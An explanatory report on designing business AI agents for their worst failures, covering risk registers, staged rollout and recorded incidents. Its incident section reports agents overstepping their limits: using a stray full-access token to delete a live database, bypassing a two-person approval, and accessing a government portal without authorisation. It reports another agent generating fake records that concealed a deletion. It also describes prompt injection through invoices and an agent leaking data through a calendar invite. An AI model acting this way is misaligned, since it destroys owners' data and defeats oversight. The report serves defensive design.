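# Designing business AI agents for their worst plausible failures and introducing them in stages

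## What business agents do and why their worst failures matter

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on other systems. A language model by itself only produces text, but an agent can look up an order, change a customer's record, send an email, pay a bill or rewrite a program, and companies now let agents do all of these things. Ordinary business software does them too, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand and a colleague can check. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and a few of its possible mistakes would do far more damage than the rest.

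One way to design for this is to start with the high-consequence areas of the business, where a wrong action would cause severe or lasting harm. Designers work out the worst failures that could plausibly happen there, set limits that keep the loss bearable, and give the agent authority in stages as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. The limits and the stages support different kinds of claim. If a bank refuses every transfer above a set amount, no agent can send a larger one, however badly it reasons, but a month of faultless work is evidence about that month's cases and others like them. Much of the subject concerns how widely each kind of claim holds and which losses neither covers.

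Surveys differ on how many companies face this problem. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 percent. Official surveys, which include many small firms, find much lower adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 18 percent of US businesses used AI of any kind in April 2026, with wholesale among the lagging sectors. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16 percent of British businesses used AI and that 7 percent of those used agents, or roughly one business in ninety overall.

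### A goal, a loop, tools and credentials

In an invented example with invented figures, a wholesaler runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads 400 supplier invoices a day, or 50 an hour, matches them to orders, updates suppliers' bank details and releases payments. Payments average $2,000, so the agent pays out about $800,000 on an ordinary day. The largest invoice is for $250,000, and the account the agent pays from holds $3 million.

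An agent starts with a goal in ordinary language, such as "pay today's invoices and query any that do not match an order". The software around the model sends it this goal, standing instructions, the text of an invoice and a description of the available tools. A tool is a function or connection through which an agent reads or changes another system. The wholesaler's agent has separate tools for searching orders, editing supplier records and releasing payments. The model responds with a request to use one of them, for instance to search for the order number printed on the invoice. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops the loop.

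When an agent makes a payment, the model only produces the request. The surrounding software sends it to the bank with a credential, a key or password that the bank recognises. The bank checks the credential, but not whether the request came from careful matching or a misread digit. An agent can therefore do whatever its credentials allow, including things its designers never intended, and those credentials determine how much damage a mistake can do. The software company PocketOS learned this when a coding agent deleted its production database.

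The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds several parts to this picture: memory, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, controls, and logs. It also describes how the model may draw up a plan that contradicts what the user wanted, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. A mistake at one step can grow at later ones, as when a made-up stock figure leads an agent to order far too much or too little. Outsiders can also cause errors on purpose through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read. For the wholesaler, that could be an instruction in an invoice to replace a supplier's bank details.

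Not all of this work needs an agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, proposes testing whether the company can define success without specifying every step. Reading invoices in hundreds of layouts, some involving part-deliveries or credit notes, passes that test fairly easily, but sending an approved sum to an account already on file fails it because a fixed script can do the job. According to IMDA, most business deployments use fixed rules for some steps and a model's judgment for others. So before it tests anything, the wholesaler can choose which steps to leave to the model.

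### Autonomy and authority

An agent's autonomy is easy to confuse with its authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person directing it. Authority is what the company permits it to read, change, send, spend or commit to.

IMDA distinguishes autonomy from authority using the example of a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without anyone approving its steps, but it cannot change files or reach outside systems, so it has a good deal of autonomy and little authority. Another version can browse the web and modify files, which gives it far more authority, but it has less autonomy because it needs a person's approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure. The same distinction applies in an accounts department. If an agent can investigate mismatched invoices by any method but has read-only access and cannot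 send anything out, the worst it can do is reach a wrong conclusion that a clerk then believes. An agent that holds the payments credential can send $250,000 to a stranger, even if it works down a strict checklist.

IMDA counts autonomy among the risk factors that make an agent's errors more likely, and the scope and reversibility of its actions among those that make errors more harmful. This distinction is useful because reducing an agent's authority can limit the harm from a single mistake, while reducing its autonomy should make mistakes rarer but doesn't by itself limit how harmful one can be.

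This division is not exact, and authority covers more than access to systems. The World Economic Forum includes in authority the power to represent the organisation and, where the company grants it, to make binding commitments, so an agent that may only write emails can still promise a supplier early payment. A resourceful agent may also reach a forbidden result through a permitted action. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, describes an agent that is barred from some action and emails a person to persuade them to take it. A list of permitted tools therefore does not fully describe what an agent can bring about.

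Companies most often adjust an agent's autonomy by deciding when a person is involved. IMDA describes a range from a person reviewing every action to a person observing and perhaps auditing the record afterwards. In between, the agent works alone until it reaches a checkpoint, where an action waits for approval by a person or a fixed rule. The usual example is a payment above a certain amount.

The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to hiring a new employee, whose duties and access a firm widens as trust grows. It adds that the similarity is only structural, since an agent has no legal responsibility and no reputation to lose. It also reports that organisations generally understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do.

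### Why a high success rate does not settle the question

Suppose that two agents each handle 400 cases a day and get 1 percent of them wrong (the rate, like the wholesaler, is invented). One drafts replies to suppliers, and a clerk reads each draft before sending it. Its errors cost the clerk a few minutes, four times a day. The other is the payments agent, which sends four wrong payments a day. The expected daily loss is the number of cases, times the error rate, times the average loss per error:

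400 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $8,000

That assumes the wholesaler recovers none of the money. The two agents have the same success rate, so a test report giving only that rate would not show any difference between them.

The $8,000 is an average, and it hides most of what the wholesaler should worry about, because a single error can cause a much larger loss. If one of the day's errors affects the largest invoice, $250,000 goes to the wrong place, about 31 times the expected figure. An error in a supplier's bank details would appear in a log as one mistake, but every later payment to that supplier uses the wrong details until someone notices.

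An agent's success rate on single steps also overstates its success rate on whole tasks. Shavit and colleagues point out that agents often need long runs of correct actions, so rare errors compound. The payments agent might have four steps: reading an invoice, matching it, checking the bank details and releasing the money. If each step independently goes right 99 percent of the time, all four go right about 96 percent of the time (0.99⁴), and the agent would make an error on about 16 invoices a day. Companies can measure this by testing the whole task, which Shavit and colleagues recommend doing in conditions as close as possible to real use.

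Rare faults are harder to measure. An agent may do well on average and still be unreliable in unusual but important cases, and Shavit and colleagues expect firms under competitive pressure to miss or ignore such cases. At the wholesaler, which handles 400 invoices a day, a fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 would occur about once every 25 working days. A one-day trial would miss it about 96% of the time.

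Many errors may also happen at once. Shavit and colleagues imagine a lender whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1 percent of the time, with a few employees to handle the failures. Then a shared fault takes down every chatbot, and lending stops because the staff can cover only about one case in a hundred. No one could have seen this coming from the routine record, so an employee who worried about it would also find it hard to justify paying for spare staff. The World Economic Forum similarly notes that several of a company's agents may run on the same model, so one weakness in it can affect all of them at once.

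Success rates are still useful for judging whether an agent saves more work than it creates. Clerks with the same bank credential make mistakes too, so a company that rejected every tool that could conceivably cause a disaster would have to reject clerks as well. Designers can decide which disasters to consider by identifying the worst plausible failure, which is the most severe failure for which someone can describe a concrete and credible chain of causes, given the agent's actual access. A forged letter that leads the agent to redirect a large supplier's payments would qualify, but the loss of money from accounts the agent has no way to access would not.

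Severity also depends on whether the company can undo the action. A clerk can delete a bad draft, but a payment is hard to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects without unreasonable expense or effort. Sometimes the company can rely on a compensating action, which is a later step that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can refund the second payment, but the wholesaler depends on the supplier's cooperation, and the bank statement will still show both payments.

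### Where the approach comes from

Most of these ideas are older than language models. Safety engineers in fields such as aircraft and chemical plants developed hazard analysis, a structured method for finding how a system could reach a harmful state. The practice of setting limits on money and speed comes from automated trading, where firms and exchanges cap what a program can do before someone steps in. For an agent, these limits are part of an operating envelope, which is the stated set of tasks, systems, data, amounts, rates and conditions within which it may act. An agent's exposure is the largest loss it can cause, under given limits, before something or someone stops it.

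The stages come from gradual software release. In a shadow run, the agent handles real cases, but the surrounding software records its actions instead of carrying them out. In a canary release, the team first applies a change to a small share of real cases and expands it only if these go well. A promotion gate is the evidence and approval a company requires before giving an agent more authority.

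The 2023 paper by Shavit and colleagues is an early attempt to bring much of this together for AI agents. They describe an agent as more or less "agentic" according to how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts, and how far it works without supervision. None of these is a matter of permission, and an agent could rank high on all of them without being able to spend a cent. Authority enters through their recommendations. Seven practices make up the list:

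- testing whether the agent suits the task
- restricting its actions and requiring approval for the weightiest, such as a large irreversible payment
- giving it cautious default behaviour
- keeping its activity legible to the user
- monitoring it automatically
- making its actions traceable to an accountable person
- keeping the means to shut it down

They divide these duties among the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the person who uses it. In their example, a user asks for cheesecake ingredients, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A more reliable model, an approval step, a more cautious user or an airline that required human consent would each have prevented the purchase.

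Shavit and colleagues call the paper's practices insufficient on their own, even for the systems of 2023, and say that none of them addresses attackers who try to hijack an agent. They also doubt that human approval works well when it is needed often, because people then give each decision less thought. They leave open how a company should decide which actions need approval.

Guidance from 2026 gives more detail on procedure. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually, with continuous monitoring, because companies cannot anticipate every risk. The World Economic Forum advises starting with work where errors have small consequences and can be reversed, then expanding authority through promotion gates. This is sensible, but months of good results on such work are rather weak evidence of how the same agent would treat a forged change of bank details. A company can also follow the advice only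 if it already knows which errors would have small consequences and be reversible.

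## Finding the high-consequence parts of a business system

To learn which errors would be small and reversible, a company can review each action the agent can take. It lists every tool and credential the agent has, writes down what each can change, traces what depends on the thing changed, and then scores each action. Scoring comes last because it relies on the earlier steps, and any action missed in those steps goes unscored.

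### Listing tools and credentials

A list of the agent's tools usually exists already, because the surrounding software has to describe them to the model. In the invented payments example, the list has five entries: reading the invoice mailbox, searching orders, editing supplier records, releasing payments, and emailing suppliers about mismatches.

A useful first step is to separate tools that only read data from tools that change something. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. About 90 percent of downloads were for software work,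 so the trend may not hold in accounts departments. General-purpose tools, such as control of a web browser, drove the growth. Their possible actions are the hardest to list, since an agent with a browser can do whatever the logged-in user can do on any site.

Credentials need their own list because they, rather than the tools' descriptions, set the limits of what the agent can do. If the wholesaler's payment tool takes an account number as an input, the agent can pay a stranger, even though everyone thinks of the tool as a way to pay suppliers. Removing a tool may not remove the agent's access. Stein points out that an agent can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token.

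Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, offers a way to question each entry. It concerns failures on the scale of national emergencies, so its examples of high-stakes settings are military systems and critical infrastructure, but the questions also suit a smaller business. Apollo considers methods for measuring a model's abilities and inclinations too immature to govern by, and looks at three things outside the model instead:

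- The deployment context is the environment and use. Designers ask whether it is high-stakes and whether a failure could cascade through connected systems.
- Affordances are what the agent's tools and connections make possible. Designers ask whether the task needs each one, then consider every action it could enable and what might follow.
- Permissions are what the company lets the agent do with those affordances. Designers cut them to the minimum the task requires, and weigh the benefit of wider permissions against the loss of human oversight.

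The wholesaler's agent needs its email tool to query invoices, but the tool can also send any text to any address, including one supplier's prices to another. Allowing the agent to email only the address on file for the supplier in question removes most of that risk. Apollo Research also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, which is a reason not to let the clerk who works with the agent every day decide what it can access.

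It is hard to consider "every action", and people miss some. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an example from tests of prompt injection in a simulated office. One defence removed dangerous tools, including email, and the measured success rate of attacks on one model fell from 40 percent to zero. But in one run the agent still got the message to the attacker by putting it in a calendar invitation sent to the attacker's address. The test only checked for an email, so it recorded the attack as a failure. A designer could have caught this by asking what each tool, whatever its name, can send outside the company.

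### Tracing what depends on each change

The next step is to identify which people and processes will later rely on each thing the agent can change. IMDA advises companies to consider how many business processes an agent supports and how critical they are. At the wholesaler, searching for an order changes nothing. Releasing a payment changes the bank balance and marks one invoice as paid. Changing a supplier's bank details affects every later payment to that supplier.

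Checks are dependencies too. Suppose a script confirms, before each payment goes out, that the destination account matches the supplier's record. If the record holds a false account number, the script approves the payment because the two numbers match.

Designers can also start from the inputs. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping all the workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. Anyone can send a document to the wholesaler's invoice mailbox. The document's text enters the model's input, the model can request a change to a supplier record, and that record determines where the money goes. So a stranger's document can redirect a payment without anyone breaking into a system.

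### Scoring impact apart from likelihood

Once the list is complete, the company needs a way to compare its entries. The table below lists all of IMDA's impact and likelihood factors, though IMDA says neither set is exhaustive.

| Factor | A failure does more harm if | A failure is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | the work tolerates little error, or critical processes rely on the agent | |
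| Sensitive data | the agent can read personal or confidential data, especially if its memory keeps them between sessions | |
| External systems | the agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests | they expose the agent to prompt injection and cyberattacks |
| Scope of actions | the agent can modify data as well as read them, or has a wide range of actions | |
| Reversibility | a change is hard to undo, for instance because it creates a contract | |
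| Autonomy | | the agent defines its own workflow |
| Task complexity | | the task has many steps or needs much analysis |
| Outside provider | | a vendor supplies or runs the agent, and the company has little view of its workings |
| System complexity | | several agents interact, or the system contains feedback loops |

Access to external systems is in both columns. For example, the wholesaler's agent receives text from strangers through its mailbox, which makes a failure more likely, and can send money through its bank connection, which makes a failure more costly.

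Most of the likelihood factors describe the agent as a whole, whereas scope and reversibility differ from one action to the next. A company can therefore start looking for high-consequence areas by scoring each action on impact alone. Before launch, it also knows more about impact than about likelihood, because it can look up how much money is in an account but has no record yet of how often the agent makes mistakes.

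IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, sorted an agent's work in roughly this way. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The changeover took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

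- Tier 1, with 60 percent of tickets, covers password resets, access requests and status enquiries, which Dayos rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or pushes back, with no engineer involved. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks.
- Tier 2, with 30 percent, covers work of moderate severity that is partly reversible, such as diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings between systems, and updating the chart of accounts (the categories in which a company records its transactions). The agent investigates and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs.
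- Tier 3, with 10 percent, covers releasing software into live use, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent does not touch these, though Dayos will reconsider particular actions as safeguards improve.

Dayos lost fairly little by banning the agent from the most severe work, since the agent still helps with 90 percent of tickets. The case is weaker evidence about safety, because Dayos reported it itself and gave no error rates.

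Some of the Tier 1 ratings are also open to question. If an impostor asks for a password reset, an engineer can reset the password again, but can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the agent's proposal doesn't help if the user is the impostor. And granting an access request seems very similar to changing permissions, which is in Tier 3.

More exact definitions might settle some of these cases. Owiredu-Ashley proposes a scale with seven levels, based on what an action did:

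- Level 0 is no harmful effect, and level 1 is a harmful attempt that a control blocked.
- Level 2 is a reversible action that affects only the current user, and level 3 is an irreversible one.
- Level 4 is an action that reaches another party or shared data.
- Level 5 is an action that expands someone's access or powers.
- Level 6 is a chain of harmful actions that become more severe.

To apply the scale, Owiredu-Ashley made a table of 24 office tools, of which 14 could only read and 10 could change something. Some of a tool's properties are the same whatever the input. Deleting a file, for instance, was irreversible because the simulated drive had no way to restore it. Other properties depend on the input, since an email may go to a colleague or to a stranger.

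Grading by severity can also change how effective a defence appears. One defence, which marks off outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, cut the attack success rate on a low-cost model from 48 to 40 percent. In the same tests, runs at the top two severity levels rose from one to three. That is far too few runs to conclude that the defence made severe outcomes more likely, but the success rate alone would not have shown the increase.

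The scale's main weakness for a payments department is that it doesn't account for amounts. Wrong payments of $20 and $250,000 are both level 4 because both reach another party.

### A register for the payments agent

The World Economic Forum recommends putting the results into a register of consequential events. It defines these as outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational impact, or a significant effect on customers. The register has six fields:

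- the action itself
- the reason it is consequential
- whether the company can reverse it
- the checkpoint it must pass
- the person who approves it
- the escalation path, which means who takes over if the normal approval breaks down

The reason is probably the most useful field, because a colleague can challenge a written reason more easily than a score. The Forum suggests that the checkpoint can be a fixed rule in software when volumes are high. It also asks companies to classify every permission as permitted, conditional or prohibited, and to consider this part of the work unfinished until every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver. The department that will use the agent identifies the consequential events, while developers provide the technical description.

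None of the six fields covers dependencies, so the invented register below includes them under the reason. It lists the most severe actions first.

| Action | Why it is consequential | Reversible? | Checkpoint | Approver | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an account not on file | Could send a stranger anything up to the $3 million in the account | Rarely | Prohibited: the payment tool accepts no account number | None | Finance director |
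| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirects every later payment to that supplier | The record, yes; payments already sent, rarely | Someone calls the supplier on a number already on file | Accounts manager | Finance director |
| Release a payment to an account on file | Could pay the wrong supplier or the wrong sum, up to $250,000 | Often, if the supplier agrees to a refund | A fixed rule compares invoice and order; a person checks large sums | Senior clerk | Accounts manager |
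| Email a supplier | Could promise early payment or reveal another supplier's prices | A promise, sometimes; a disclosure, no | A fixed rule limits recipients and attachments | Purchasing manager | Accounts manager |

Changing bank details looks like clerical work. Nobody spends any money, and a clerk can restore the old account number in a few seconds. It ranks above releasing a payment because of what happens afterwards. Suppose one supplier sends 20 of the 400 daily invoices (another invented figure), at the average of $2,000 each. A false account number in its record would divert $40,000 a day. If the supplier takes ten working days to notice that its money is missing, the loss is:

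20 × $2,000 × 10 = $400,000

A single wrong release costs $2,000 on average and $250,000 at most. The diverted payments exceed that maximum on the seventh day.

If a small supplier sends two invoices in those ten days, the false record costs $4,000, much less than a mistake with the largest invoice. But for any given supplier, a false record diverts the next payment and every later one until someone notices, so it is at least as bad as sending one of those payments to the wrong account. The money is also harder to recover, because it goes to someone who intends to keep it. A payment released by mistake to an account on file goes to a company that the wholesaler knows and will probably deal with again.

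A company that scores only the edit would miss all this. IMDA's reversibility factor helps, since it includes changes that trigger later obligations. The edit and the payment both seem to belong at level 4 on Owiredu-Ashley's proposed scale, because a supplier record is shared data and a payment reaches another party. Someone could also argue that the edit belongs at level 5 because it gives a stranger ongoing access to future payments, so two careful people could apply the same definitions and disagree about the most important entry in the register.

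### How scores can mislead

Many companies turn such scores into a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. Cox also showed that they can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

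*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, so the leak with the larger spills gets the higher rating. But the other leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

The fault is worst where severe events are rare and common ones are mild. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how Cox demonstrated this with a grid of four cells. Risk is frequency times severity, and frequency falls as severity rises:

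frequency = z − severity

The grid rates a hazard as medium if either its frequency or its severity is high, and as low if neither is. Suppose every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium rating, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both gets a low rating, but its risk is about 0.141. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so the company would do better by ranking them at random. Real businesses may well resemble this example, because they guard most closely against their most severe errors and so make them rare.

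It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which the more severe infections were rarer. The matrix ranked the low and medium risks correctly, although risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversed rankings only after adding artificial data points that followed the same trend. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

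Multiplying scores is also a problem because the numbers only give an order, so a severity of 4 on a five-point scale isn't twice as bad as a 2. Krisper criticises a common engineering method that multiplies severity by other scores, including one for how easily people can detect the fault, because a hazard is no less severe when it is easy to detect. If a company copied Dayos's three questions and multiplied the answers, an action that could empty the bank account might get a moderate score just because a person could review it. IMDA does not explain how Dayos combined its scores.

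Different raters can also give significantly different scores, which the international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists as a limitation of the matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found in two online experiments with 2,699 participants that a matrix did not always inform people better than text. The matrix's design also matters. According to *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet about this research, people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with one kind of matrix and 11 of 18 with another.

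Precise definitions can reduce disagreement between raters. Owiredu-Ashley had three AI models from different companies rate plain descriptions of 188 test runs on the seven-level scale. Their ratings exactly matched those of a rule-based program in 86 to 97 percent of cases. But the cases all came from a single simulated office, and raters can agree and still be wrong.

Krisper would replace matrices with numbers. Analysts estimate a plausible range for each quantity, simulate many combinations, and plot the probability that losses will exceed any given amount. The company then compares the curve with the losses it is willing to accept. This avoids the problems of ordinal scores, and it suits estimates of severity for a payments agent because the amounts are on record. It is less convincing for likelihood, since nobody has good data on how often a new agent will accept a forged letter. Estimates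 could range from almost never to several times a year, and the curve would mostly reflect the range the analyst chose.

A reasonable compromise for the wholesaler is to rank the actions in its register by possible loss in dollars and note separately whatever it knows about likelihood. That ranking would still miss small, repeated losses like the fuel leak. At the invented error rate of 1 percent, routine mistakes cost up to $8,000 a day, so over fifty working days they could cost as much as the $400,000 diversion. The wholesaler therefore also needs a separate tally of frequent small errors.

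### Harmless actions that combine

Each entry so far covers a single action, but some actions do harm only in combination. The hypothetical agent is allowed to read an order containing one supplier's prices and to email another supplier about an invoice. If it includes those prices in the email, it leaks confidential data. Owiredu-Ashley's table puts all read-only tools at level 0, which is sensible for a single action but doesn't account for this combined risk. The World Economic Forum makes a similar point about multi-agent systems, where every component may work as certified and the whole system may still breach company policy.

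People and models that score recorded actions can also miss such chains. In a few of Owiredu-Ashley's test runs, the agent sent data to an outsider and then deleted the original. All three AI models scored each of these runs at level 4 for the email and did not account for the added harm of the deletion.

Designers can check combinations of tools directly. The wholesaler's five tools make only ten pairs, which two people could discuss in an afternoon. But this soon becomes unmanageable as tools are added, because 24 tools make 276 pairs and 2,024 sets of three, even ignoring the order in which the agent uses them. Taint tracing reduces the work by letting designers concentrate on routes from untrusted data to an action in the register.

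At the wholesaler, the combination that most needs attention is editing bank details and releasing payments. If an agent can do both, one forged letter could lead it to complete a transfer with nobody else involved. Accountants have long divided such duties between employees for the same reason. Designers will still overlook some combinations if they only work forwards from a list of tools. Hazard analysis can find some of these by starting from a harmful outcome and working back to its possible causes.

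## What recorded agent failures show

Designers can also learn about dangerous combinations from past failures. PocketOS's loss of its database in April 2026 is one of the better documented, because both PocketOS and the cloud company that held its data published accounts.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the deletion the day after it happened. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the cloud company Railway's version once it had recovered the data. Together they give this sequence:

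1. On April 24, a coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail was not what a system expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
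3. To do that it needed a credential called a token. It found one on the user's machine, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account.
4. The agent sent one delete command with the token. Railway's system accepted it and deleted the volume immediately, without asking anyone to confirm. The volume held the live database.
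5. The volume's backups were on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest other copy that PocketOS could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile PocketOS restored the old copy. Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their reservations.

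Crane is the only source for the first two steps. Railway confirms that the agent used a token from the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but Railway presumably learned this from Crane, since its servers would have received only the command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

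Other reports describe the agent's task differently. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Business Today attributes its account to Crane, but his post mentions no such command. The difference matters because an agent that interprets a deletion instruction too broadly is a more familiar problem than one that deletes things unprompted.

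Reports also disagree about how much data PocketOS got back. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware quotes an April 27 message in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. But Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report by the security company Cyera, still described some data as permanently lost a month after the recovery. The two companies involved are probably right, and the other accounts seem to be based on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

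Railway contradicts one of Crane's claims, that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one tied to a single project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

### What made the loss large

Several conditions had to coincide, and removing any one would have helped a great deal. The command would have failed if the token had been limited to the staging environment. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup somewhere else, it could have restored that within hours. Railway did hold separate "disaster backups" at another site, but its system showed PocketOS's backups as unavailable after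 the deletion, so for a weekend Crane had good reason to think three months of records were gone.

Written rules against destructive commands did not help. PocketOS had its own, and Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions contained similar ones. Both sets of rules were text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced them. Quick detection did not help either, because the whole loss had occurred before anyone could react.

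The case also shows that if a company's review of tools and credentials lists only the credentials it has issued to an agent, it will miss others the agent can find. The invented wholesaler's payment tool doesn't accept account numbers, but if the accounts manager has left a banking key in a file on the same machine, the agent could use it to send its own request to the bank and pay a stranger.

### The agent's "confession"

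Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Many headlines used the reply, and Crane presents it as an admission "on the record".

The model generated its reply the way it generates all text, by continuing from its input, which here included a question from someone who had just lost his database. Crane can compare the rules the reply lists with those in his project files, and a log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before sending the command. But "I guessed" is a claim about what caused an earlier output, and nothing in the published accounts shows that the model could identify that cause. It could have produced the same apology if it had deleted the volume for some other reason.

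A false belief about the environment is a plausible but unproven cause of the PocketOS failure. Better evidence would come from running the same agent many times in a harmless copy of the system and changing one condition at a time, such as whether the volume is labelled as live. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes such a test.

### Other deletions and outages

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) recounts that the user had told the agent in ordinary language not to touch the live system. As at PocketOS, the live system was protected by an instruction rather than a checkpoint. Cyera says the agent then generated fake records to hide the deletion. That purpose is an inference, but fake records make a loss harder to notice whatever their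 cause.

Press reports tied two outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to its own AI coding tools, Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. In Halamish and Tokarev's summary of the reports, one agent chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment while troubleshooting, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that account. Even if the reports are correct, the model may not be the main thing to fix, because someone had given the agent enough access to delete a live service while looking for a fault.

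Adversa AI, a security company, counts the 13-hour outage among nine cases in fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. In one, an agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a two-person approval step. An approval step does little if the agent's credentials exempt it. Adversa AI also found that the agent's goal was usually correct and routine, such as clearing a cache, and that the damage came from details of how a computer interprets a typed command. It estimates that users had switched off the safeguards in perhaps half of the cases.

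It is much less certain that an agent was involved in a case from October 2026. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Anonymous sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that it had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

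TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian-language report, the channel first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that it had investigated and blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff declined to comment. These versions may not conflict as much as they seem to, since people could describe an employee giving an agent too much access as either human error or an AI failure. But nobody has shown publicly that an agent touched the files.

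Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that the raw footage survived, so Mastiff can cut the season again. Whoever deleted the edit, a working backup might have limited the delay to an afternoon.

### Agents that reached other people's systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that investigators do not believe the agent reached personal medical information. *The Tireless Threat*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server and that OpenAI informed the Australian authorities on September 10. It says OpenAI had detected the access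 three months earlier, but accounts differ on the date of detection.

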